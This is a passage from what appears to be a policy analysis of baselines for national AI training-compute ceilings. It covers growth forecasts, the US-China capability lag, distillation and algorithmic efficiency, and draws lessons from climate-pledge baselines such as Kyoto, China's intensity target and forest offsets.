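At five years, the parameter band spans a factor of less than eight, while the widest prediction band spans a factor of nearly 300. The standard deviation is between 0.44 and 0.75, so the invented value of 0.5 in the opening example was about right. With the same cut-offs of 10 and 90 percent, the status of a ceiling for mid-2030 is undetermined if the ceiling is within a factor of about four of the median, or within a factor of nine if the scatter is 0.7.

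Collecting more data on past models reduces uncertainty about the trend line but barely narrows the range predicted for individual future models. Five years ahead, the scatter of individual models around the trend still accounts for most of the error.

Neither band allows for a change in the trend itself. The fit to frontier models before GPT-3 had a narrow interval, but later models fell outside it because growth had slowed. No formula based on the residuals of a straight line can predict such a change, so anticipating one requires looking at the components of the growth.

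### What the growth consists of

For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI has fitted separate trends to the inputs of its hardware method. The number of chips has grown about 1.69x a year, the length of training runs 1.53x and the speed of the chips 1.41x. Utilisation may have risen slightly, by 1.1x, but data are available for only 22 models.

These rates multiply to about 3.6x, less than the 4.2x growth rate of training compute over the period. Epoch AI attributes the difference to different models missing data for different inputs. When it used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year, with 80 percent of the bootstrap results between 3.6x and 4.9x. So the decomposition works, though the difference between 3.6x and 4.3x suggests roughly how much missing data can affect the result.

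Spending provides another check. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023 (95 percent interval 2.0–3.1). This cost includes only energy and the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up. Buying the hardware costs far more, about $800 million for GPT-4 compared with $40 million for the run. Individual cost estimates are accurate only to within a factor of three to five.

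Costs seem to have risen faster recently. Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x (own calculation), very close to the 5x growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, less than a third of the growth now comes from better chip performance per dollar, and the rest comes from higher spending. Chip technology improves fairly steadily, but spending depends on what investors expect and could stop growing within a year.

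### Why training runs have outgrown the supply of chips

Sales of new AI computing power grew faster than training compute in 2023, at roughly 6x a year, but since 2024 they have grown more slowly than training compute, at about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply only if runs use a larger share of the world's chips or use them for longer.

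The largest developers have been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's stock therefore grew roughly fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI still used only 10 to 15 percent of the chips in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent.

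This leaves some room for growth, but less than it appears. If the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. For fourfold growth to continue, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI doubts this is possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

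A single training run uses much less than a company's total compute. At 40 percent utilisation, Grok 4's training compute corresponds to about 150,000 H100s running for 100 days, or between 1 and 2 percent of the chips operating in mid-2025 (own calculation). If the largest run grows 5x a year and the chip supply 2.5x, with no change in the length of runs, one run would need a tenth of the world's chips by around 2028. OpenAI used little more than that share for everything it did in 2025, including serving its customers. The trend could continue past that point only if a developer devoted to one model a share of the world's chips that today supports an entire company.

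### The limit on how long a run can last

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI finds that training time for the five largest language models at any time since 2020 has grown 1.4x a year (1.3–1.5).

This can't go on for long, because a developer who starts early is stuck with old chips and old methods. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$. For a model due on a fixed date, a run of length $L$ must start $L$ years earlier, with technology that is worse by a factor of $e^{-gL}$. Its effective compute is then proportional to

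$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is largest at $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35x, so $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.4$ and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This simple version reproduces Epoch AI's central estimate. Its interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because nobody knows the speed of algorithmic progress very well.

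On the current trend, training runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth would then have to come from the other inputs. Dividing the 5x trend by 1.4x leaves 3.6x a year (own calculation). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* measures this remaining growth more directly, by calculating how much compute each model's hardware could have delivered in one year. That quantity grew 3.2x a year (2.3–4.3), while training compute grew 4.8x.

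Developers might compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. They can also add new chips mid-run, which weakens the argument for keeping runs short. The limit is therefore a reason to lower the expected growth rate after 2027, but it doesn't mean growth must slow by a particular date.

### What a bottom-up baseline adds

An alternative to extrapolating a line is to forecast each input and multiply the results. Epoch AI does this for the largest run in its model-count scenarios, using investment, hardware price-performance and the length of the run. The median scenario is less independent of the fitted line than it looks, because Epoch AI derived its investment trend of about 3x a year from the compute trend so that the scenario would continue that trend.

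The bottom-up version helped Epoch AI find a problem when it added up the resources required. In its first draft, the largest run in 2030 used a $300 billion cluster, and all the predicted training runs together would have required an implausible amount of electricity. Epoch AI lowered the figure to $200 billion. That still implies about 50 gigawatts for training, half of the 100 gigawatts it expects all AI data centres to have. Extrapolating from past models alone would not have revealed the problem.

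The revised figures may also provide too little money to sustain the trend. Epoch AI starts from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, so reaching $200 billion five years later means growth of only 2.3x a year. If hardware improves 1.3x a year and runs lengthen 1.13x a year, as the median scenario assumes, compute would grow about 3.4x a year (own calculation), well below the 4.6x that the scenario is supposed to continue.

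The next table shows how much the baseline for the largest run in mid-2030 depends on how the inputs change. Every row assumes growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 until mid-2027, which may be too high, since no run larger than Grok 4 has a published estimate (own calculation).

| Assumption after mid-2027 | Growth per year | Largest run in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 5x | $1.6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP |
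| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6x | $6 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP |
| Runs also stop taking a larger share of the world's chips | 2.5x | $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP |
| Spending on the largest run stops growing | 1.5x | $4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP |

A ceiling of $10^{30}$ FLOP would have a depth of 0.2 in the first case and would be empty in the others. The choice of row moves the baseline by up to 1.6 orders of magnitude, which is more than the width of the parameter band. An analyst who uses the fitted line is implicitly choosing the first row, which requires developers to find more money and a larger share of the world's chips every year. Assigning a probability to each row would be better, though the probabilities would have to come from judgement rather than from a dataset.

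For a country with few models, the inputs can give at least an upper limit on training compute. The equivalent of 100,000 H100s running for nine months at 40 percent utilisation delivers about $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP (own calculation). The 32,000 at Sines in Portugal could deliver about $3 \times 10^{26}$. If Portugal had no other large cluster, and the pledge counted runs by data centre location, a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP would not constrain it until someone installed more chips. This conclusion doesn't depend on any growth rate, and anyone can update it when new data centre capacity opens.

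## What training compute misses about national AI development

A government that caps training compute usually wants to limit what its country's models can do, and it uses the size of training runs as a proxy for capability. China offers the best test of that proxy because it is the only country besides the United States with enough large models for a comparison over several years.

China's lag in AI looks longer when measured by training compute than by capability. On Epoch AI's trends, China was about two years behind in training compute in January 2025. But Epoch AI also finds that China trailed the United States in capability by only seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025.

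### Measuring both lags the same way

The capability figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

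The two-year compute figure is the time needed to catch up to the leader's level at China's own, slower growth rate, while the capability figure is the time since the leader was at China's present level. Measured the second way, the compute lag in January 2025 was 15 to 16 months (own calculation). The samples also differ, since the compute trends use each side's ten largest models and the ECI comparison uses only each side's best model.

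The contrast between the two-year and seven-month figures is partly an artefact, but a large gap remains, and it is starker when individual models are compared. Epoch AI lists both compute and capability for some models, although its compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.

| Model | Country | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 125.8 |
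| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 145.3 |

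Training Qwen3-Max took less compute than training GPT-4 had 30 months earlier, but its ECI score was only about five months behind the American frontier (own calculation). Training Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute as training Qwen3-235B Thinking, and it scored two points higher, a difference well within the margin of error.

### The gap in 2026

Estimates for 2026 mostly put the lag behind the American frontier at four to eight months, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The model looked only two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

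CAISI's scores suggest why. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a mostly private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46 and 79 percent. Public test questions can leak into training data, and a test is little use for comparing the leading models when they all get nearly perfect scores. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its eight-month estimate more credible than DeepSeek's two-month estimate.

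The gap may have narrowed a little since then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, is about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a rough proxy for the national gap. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

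For cybersecurity alone, the British government's AI Security Institute finds in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds a slightly longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

Some comparisons suggest an even smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as almost completely closed, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 percent. That estimate is the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench, and converting it into months would require knowing how quickly scores rise. Rankings also change with each release. The Korea Times' *As world debates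 risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September.

The best estimate of the lag in overall capability is probably six to eight months, because CAISI's private tests are the hardest to game. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, which could bias its estimate, but even the longest of these estimates is far shorter than the lag in compute.

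### Why China is closer in capability

One explanation is that Chinese developers get more capability from each operation. The scarcity of good chips gave them a strong reason to economise. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gets some of the benefit of compute that someone else paid for.

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation, the extraction of capabilities from American models. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Several Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress.

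There is some evidence of large-scale distillation, but much less about how much it contributed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. They also point out that followers can learn from publications, rumours and a model's behaviour, or simply from knowing that something is possible. None of the sources separates the effects of these channels from real gains in efficiency.

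If Chinese developers' efficiency comes from their own work, a ceiling on Chinese training compute would leave them free to keep improving at the same rate. If it depends on distilling American models, Chinese capability will partly follow American training compute, which a Chinese ceiling doesn't limit. A joint ceiling would then restrain China more than a Chinese ceiling alone.

The next year may help to tell these explanations apart. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November 2026, reports that American companies have tightened their defences against distillation and that the gap could grow to nine months. The United States restricted rented chips at about the same time, which will make it harder to separate the effects of the two changes.

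### Compute outside the counted run

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the behavior that led to correct answers.

Reinforcement learning is part of training, so a well-drafted ceiling should count it, but outsiders have trouble estimating it. Much of the work is generating attempts, which an estimate based on parameters and pretraining tokens leaves out. An estimate based on hardware can be too high if it overstates how fast the chips run. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach no more than about 20 percent of peak speed during reinforcement learning, half the rate that Epoch AI assumed for Llama 2. In Epoch AI's table, the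 July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scores six ECI points higher than the April version, but both have the same compute estimate.

Models trained this way also use more compute when they answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about $10^{14}$ operations to write 500 tokens. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it needs about $10^{16}$ (own calculation). The answer may be much better with reasoning, but the model's training compute is the same. Under a ceiling on training compute, a country can therefore still gain capability by using more compute when its models run, as long as it has the chips.

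Developers also spend heavily before the final training run. They test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they used figures from stock-market filings.

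| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to about 12 percent without them. Z.ai's total excludes hardware the company owns.

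Denain and Wu expected followers to devote more of their budget to final runs, since they can skip experiments that the leaders have already done. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. Their spending does show that a limit on final runs would cover little of the R&D budget. A ceiling that halved OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024 would have cut its R&D compute spending by less than 5 percent, even if OpenAI had moved none of the money into experiments (own calculation).

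### Algorithmic efficiency and a frozen ceiling

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given number of operations. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. A run's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date. This is how much compute the methods of that date would have needed to get the same result.

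Estimates of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency vary widely. Epoch AI assumes 3x a year in its work on the length of training runs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. That corresponds to 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x (own calculation).

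Comparing individual models gives even less consistent estimates. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored higher in March 2025 than GPT-4 had two years earlier, with a ninth of the training compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by at least 3x a year. Comparing Gemma with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had nearly the same score nine months earlier, gives a rate of about 30x a year (own calculations). Differences between developers outweigh the yearly trend in such pairs. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other with similar scores, but their training compute differed by a factor of almost 90. R1 also reasons at length before it answers, so some of its apparent efficiency comes from using more compute at the time of use.

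Suppose, then, that a country freezes its largest run at $10^{26}$ FLOP for two years, and that efficiency grows 3x or 6x a year.

| | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute after two years | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Effective compute, at the starting efficiency | $9 \times 10^{26}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ |

The country fully complies with its pledge, yet its best model is still equivalent to one from a training run 9 or 36 times as large as the ceiling. If compute would otherwise have grown four- to fivefold a year, the pledge has a depth of 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude, which is very demanding by the compute test.

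A freeze on training compute would still slow a country's progress, because without it the country would have had both the extra compute and the better methods. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the country would progress at about 40 to 55 percent of its normal rate. After two years it would be roughly a year behind where it would otherwise have been (own calculation). Distillation or more inference compute would shorten that delay.

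In other cases, a ceiling can block some training runs but barely limit capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, an American ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025 would have ruled out Grok 3 and Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5, which scored higher than either. However, OpenAI may have relied on larger models or their outputs while developing GPT-5, in which case the ceiling would have affected it indirectly.

### Why people still count compute

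Compute has practical advantages over capability. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they start it, so a regulator can stop it in advance. Large runs also need physical equipment, which is harder to hide than an efficient training method that can fit in a short document. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would occupy about 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days (own calculation).

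Models trained with much more compute are also still generally more capable. In early 2023, GPT-4 had almost 90 times the training compute of Falcon-40B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, and scored 24 points higher on the ECI. Among countries, the United States has by far the most compute and, according to Epoch AI, developed every model at the capability frontier from 2023 to 2025.

Distillation still depends on compute, because somebody had to train the stronger model first. This is a good argument that compute sets a worldwide ceiling on capability, but a much weaker one for judging a single country, whose capability may come from compute counted elsewhere. Near the frontier, Grok 4 performed almost no better than Qwen3-235B Thinking despite using a hundred times as much compute. Compute therefore looks like a reasonable guide to which countries can reach the frontier, but it doesn't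 reliably show how far apart those countries are.

### Adjusting the baseline for efficiency

An obvious repair is to write the baseline in effective compute. For an ordinary ceiling, though, the adjustment changes nothing if efficiency grows by the same factor $A$ a year with or without the pledge. After $t$ years, the depth in effective compute is

$$D = \log_{10}\big(B(T)\,A^t\big) - \log_{10}\big(C\,A^t\big) = \log_{10} B(T) - \log_{10} C$$

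The efficiency terms cancel, leaving the original depth, unless the pledge itself changes how fast efficiency improves. Suppose a ceiling pushes developers to improve efficiency 6x a year instead of 3x. The two-year freeze against fivefold annual growth then has a depth of 0.8 instead of 1.4 (own calculation). A ceiling could also slow efficiency gains, and so increase the depth, if developers need large runs to discover better methods.

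A government that wants to hold capability constant would have to lower its FLOP ceiling every year as training becomes more efficient. To match what $10^{26}$ FLOP achieves with today's methods, the ceiling after two years would be $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP if efficiency improves 3x a year, or $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ if it improves 6x. After five years, the two ceilings would differ 32-fold (own calculation). This uncertainty adds to the forecast error in compute, so the government would need to revise the ceiling regularly against measured capability.

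### A baseline built on capability

The other option is to extrapolate the index instead of compute. The frontier has risen fairly steadily, by 14 ECI points a year since OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models not trained to reason improved by only 6 points a year. An index reflects gains from reinforcement learning, distillation and better methods, so nobody has to measure them separately.

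An analyst could estimate a national baseline by subtracting the country's usual lag from the frontier trend. China's usual lag is seven months, which puts its baseline 8 points below a frontier that rises 14 points a year. Its lag has historically ranged from four to 14 months, which puts the baseline 5 to 16 points below (own calculation). If China pledged to stay at least 10 points behind, the threshold would fall within that range, so an analyst couldn't tell whether the pledge would require any change.

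A single index can give two estimates of the same lag. According to Epoch AI, the gap between open and closed models has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, but at 14 points of progress a year, 8 points is almost seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so a lag in months depends on when the last jump happened. Scores are also uncertain, and the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 148.8 to 157.2, which is about seven months of progress (own calculation) and as wide as the average gap between the two countries.

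Benchmark scores also depend on test conditions. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Z.ai wanted a high score, but developers under a capability ceiling would want a low one, and they could withhold the useful prompt or train a model to do badly on known tests. Benchmarks also go out of date, and the organisations that maintain an index change its contents, so a pledge would have to name a fixed version. That version might become too easy for the best models before the target date.

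A capability index is better for reviewing a pledge than for enforcing a ceiling, mainly because nobody can measure a model's capability until someone has trained it. A review could use compute to check whether the ceiling held back training runs, and private tests like CAISI's to check whether the country's models fell further behind. If the runs stayed below the baseline and the models fell no further behind, the government kept a demanding promise about compute, but that promise did little to slow the country's AI development.

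## How baselines have worked in climate pledges

Governments have judged each other's climate pledges against baselines since the 1990s. Those baselines have failed in several ways, and an AI agreement could repeat most of these failures.

### Russia and Ukraine under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. Each country received allowances equal to its limit and could sell any it did not use. Russia and Ukraine received enough to emit as much each year as they had in 1990.

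But the Soviet economy had collapsed, and by 1997 both countries' emissions were already far below the 1990 level. From 2008 to 2012, Russia emitted roughly a third less than in 1990, and Ukraine emitted less than half its 1990 level. Neither country needed a climate policy for this, so actual emissions are a fair estimate of the baseline. By that estimate, the Russian limit had a depth of about −0.2 orders of magnitude, and the Ukrainian limit had a depth below −0.3 (own calculation).

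Russia ended the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period with unused allowances for more than 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. A pledge that requires no cuts normally has no effect, but it can do harm if the unused allowances can be sold, because a buyer can then emit more without anyone else emitting less. Russia's generous limit may still have been necessary to have a treaty at all, since the protocol could not enter into force without either Russia or the United States, and the United States had refused to ratify it.

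The limit was based on a historical record that no government could inflate, but it was still far too high. An AI agreement could repeat this mistake if a country lost much of its access to chips and then accepted a ceiling based on its earlier growth. The mistake would matter more if countries could trade compute allowances.

### China's carbon-intensity target

In November 2009 China promised to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. Critics said carbon intensity would fall that much anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) called that claim "demonstrably false". Two groups of economists soon tried to settle the question quantitatively.

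In *Looking ahead from Copenhagen* (2010), published on the policy site VoxEU, Carraro and Tavoni first looked at existing forecasts. Both the US Energy Information Administration and the International Energy Agency expected China's intensity to fall by about 45 percent under business as usual. Carraro and Tavoni then extrapolated from the historical relation between income and intensity:

$$\frac{I_{2020}}{I_{2005}} = \left(\frac{Y_{2020}}{Y_{2005}}\right)^{e}$$

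Here $I$ is carbon intensity, $Y$ is income per person, and $e$ is the elasticity, the percentage change in intensity when income rises by 1 percent. China's elasticity had been about −0.5 over the previous 20 years, but only −0.3 since 2004. South Korea's had been −0.25 at similar incomes.

*How Ambitious are China and India's Emissions Intensity Targets?* (Stern and Jotzo, 2010) uses a more detailed model, which compares 85 countries and separates the effects of fuel mix, industrial structure and climate from underlying energy efficiency. In the preferred scenario, China keeps closing its efficiency gap with the United States at the recent rate of about 2.5 percent of the gap a year. Two alternative scenarios extend China's own past rates of improvement.

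The table shows the baselines from both publications. The last column compares each with the midpoint of China's target, a 42.5 percent cut (own calculation).

| Baseline assumption | Fall in intensity, 2005 to 2020 | Baseline intensity compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Energy agencies' 2009 forecasts | About 45% | 4% below |
| Income elasticity of the past 20 years | 41% | 3% above |
| Efficiency gains of 1971 to 2007 continue | 38% | 8% above |
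| Efficiency gains of 2000 to 2007 continue | 33% | 17% above |
| Income elasticity since 2004 | 27% | 27% above |
| Gradual convergence with the United States | 24% | 32% above |
| South Korea's income elasticity | 23% | 34% above |

Depending on the baseline, the target ranged from empty to fairly demanding. Carraro and Tavoni did not settle the question, but thought that energy scenarios made it look most likely that the target was empty. Stern and Jotzo concluded that it was ambitious. They argued that the rapid gains between 1979 and 2000 came from catching up with more efficient countries, so a forecaster shouldn't expect them to continue. Epoch AI similarly explains the early growth of language models as catching up.

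Much of the disagreement was about which policies belong in a baseline. The agencies' forecasts assumed that China would have 114 gigawatts of wind and nuclear power by 2020, up from 14 at the time. Stern's *What is Business as Usual for China and India?* (2010) explains that commentators saw no extra effort in the target because standard scenarios already included China's strong energy policies. *A Clear-Eyed Look at China's Climate Target*, by the environmental group NRDC, points out that five years earlier, the American agency's assumptions had implied a fall in intensity of only 22 percent. NRDC took the change as evidence of what China had already done.

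Both sides could therefore be right about different questions. China's policies may have changed its emissions a great deal, even if its Copenhagen promise added little to those policies. This is the managerial school's timing problem again, since a baseline from 2004 gives the target more depth than one from 2009.

China later reported that its carbon intensity had fallen by about 48 percent by 2020, more than it had promised. This didn't settle the argument either, because one would expect the same result from an easy target or from a demanding one that the government took seriously.

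Whether India's pledge to cut its emissions intensity by 20 to 25 percent was demanding depends on the period used for the baseline. Stern and Jotzo found that intensity would fall by 28 or 29 percent if recent progress continued, which is more than India promised, but by only 2 percent at the average rate since 1971.

Stern and Jotzo also compared countries' targets with each other, which requires no estimate of what any country would have done without its pledge. The United States had proposed to cut its emissions by 17 percent over the same period. If its economy grew 2.5 percent a year, that implied about the same fall in emissions intensity as China's target. Jotzo (2010), in *Comparing the Copenhagen emissions targets*, likewise judged the targets of key developing countries commensurate with those of developed ones. Such comparisons help in judging fairness, but all the targets could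 still require no more than the countries would have done anyway.

### Baselines written by the pledging country

A government can also set its own baseline. In 2015 Turkey pledged to emit up to 21 percent less in 2030 than it otherwise would. It projected business-as-usual emissions of 1,175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so the target was 929 million. Turkey was then emitting about 475 million tonnes a year, which meant it could nearly double its emissions and still meet the target.

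Turkish emissions would have had to grow by 6.2 percent a year to reach the projected level, but from 1990 to 2015 they grew by about 3.1 percent a year. At the historical rate, they would reach about 750 million tonnes in 2030, well under the target. The pledge therefore has a depth of 0.1 against Turkey's projection and −0.1 against its historical trend (own calculations).

In 2022, Turkey announced a stricter pledge to limit emissions to about 695 million tonnes, 41 percent below the old projection. Its emissions that year were about 560 million tonnes, so the target still left room for growth of almost a quarter. Measured against the historical trend instead of the projection, the cut is only about 8 percent (own calculation).

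South Korea changed the baseline of its pledge from projected emissions to actual ones. In 2015 it promised to emit 37 percent less in 2030 than the 851 million tonnes projected for that year. In 2020 it restated the target as a cut of 24.4 percent from its actual 2017 emissions. Both versions set the 2030 target at 536 million tonnes. In 2021 the government tightened the target to 40 percent below 2018 emissions, or about 437 million tonnes.

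The absolute version is easier to check because nobody has to accept South Korea's projection to see whether the country complied. It also prevents the government from loosening its target by raising the projection. But outside analysts still need a baseline to judge whether the target requires any effort.

Baselines can differ widely even when no country deliberately inflates its own. The Danish Energy Agency's *National Greenhouse Gas Emissions Baseline Scenarios* (2013), written with the OECD and UNEP's Risø Centre, describes how ten developing countries prepared theirs. Five of the ten had defined their pledges relative to a baseline. There was no international guidance on how to construct one, and no agreed definition.

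Economic growth had the largest effect in most countries. Several governments used official growth targets as forecasts, although targets express what a government hopes for. The Brazilian contributors said that governments "must be optimistic" about growth, and that this was the main reason Brazil's official baseline differed from independent studies. Ethiopia's government assumed growth of 11 percent a year for other purposes, but its emissions baseline used 8 percent, close to outside forecasts. If emissions grow in line with the economy, the higher rate would have made the baseline 50 percent higher after 15 years (own calculation).

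Governments also treated existing policies differently. Thailand left out all climate policies because it wasn't sure how far it had implemented them. Indonesia screened its policies one by one. South Africa prepared baselines with and without existing policies, then officially adopted a range based on the one without. According to the Danish Energy Agency and its partners, this was a political decision made after the modelling. Under a no-policy baseline, a government gets credit for policies it adopted before its pledge.

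Baselines also vary with the choice of model. A simple top-down model multiplies future economic output by emissions per unit of output. A bottom-up model adds up the energy use of individual technologies, but usually represents the links between economic sectors less completely. Both can leave out something important, and countries often chose whichever model they had the staff and data to run. India commissioned five baseline studies to compare approaches. The results varied significantly, and the government adopted none as its official baseline.

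Few of the ten countries tested how much their results depended on their assumptions. For political reasons, Brazil ran no formal tests, and its contributors said the modelling decisions had been more political than technical. Interested parties outside government can also push a baseline up. Mexican companies complained that their country's baseline was too conservative and suggested values that would have raised projected emissions considerably.

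A government could inflate a compute baseline with much less effort. Epoch AI's growth interval for frontier language models is 4x to 6x a year. Over five years, the two ends of that interval produce baselines that differ almost eightfold, and the government could cite a respectable source for either. National AI strategies are another tempting source, but, like official growth targets, they describe what a government would like to achieve.

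A government that pledges to stay below a ceiling benefits from a high baseline, while one that pledges to expand benefits from a low one. If a government makes both kinds of pledge, reviewers should check whether it uses the same forecast of its chip supply for each.

### Forest projects and synthetic controls

Forest-carbon projects provide the best direct test of baselines drawn from past trends. Companies and other organisations run these projects to prevent deforestation, and sell a carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they claim to have kept out of the atmosphere. The claim depends on a baseline, the deforestation expected without the project. They generally based it on the region's average deforestation over the ten years before the project began.

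In 2020, West, Börner and colleagues examined projects to reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. Brazil introduced strong measures against deforestation after 2004, and forest loss fell sharply until 2012. Projects with baselines from the years before 2004 therefore probably got credit for reductions that the government achieved.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, extended the work to 27 projects in six other countries. They replaced each project's baseline with a synthetic control, a weighted average of similar places that had no project:

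$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j = 1$$

Here $Y_{jt}$ is deforestation in comparison area $j$ in year $t$, and $w_j$ is that area's weight. An algorithm chooses the weights so that the weighted average matches the project site as closely as possible before the project begins. After that date, the difference between the site and its synthetic control is the project's estimated effect. If a change in crop prices or national policy affects all the areas, it affects both sides of the comparison.

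For each project, West and colleagues drew 1,000 circular areas of the same size at random and kept those under similar deforestation pressure. They tested the method by choosing weights from the first half of the years before the project and checking the match in the second half. They also ran placebo tests by applying the method to areas that never had a project. Any effect found there is noise, so a project counts as successful only if its effect stands out from the placebo results.

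In the published version of the study, only eight of 26 projects showed any evidence of reducing deforestation, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports. For the 18 projects with enough public data, the developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. Only 5.4 million of these, or 6.1 percent, probably represented real reductions, according to the researchers' account for the forestry research centre CIFOR. The baselines had overstated the benefit about 16-fold (own calculation).

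By November 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their own emissions, almost three times the estimated real reductions. As with Russia's allowances, an inflated baseline did the most harm where someone could use the resulting credits to justify higher emissions.

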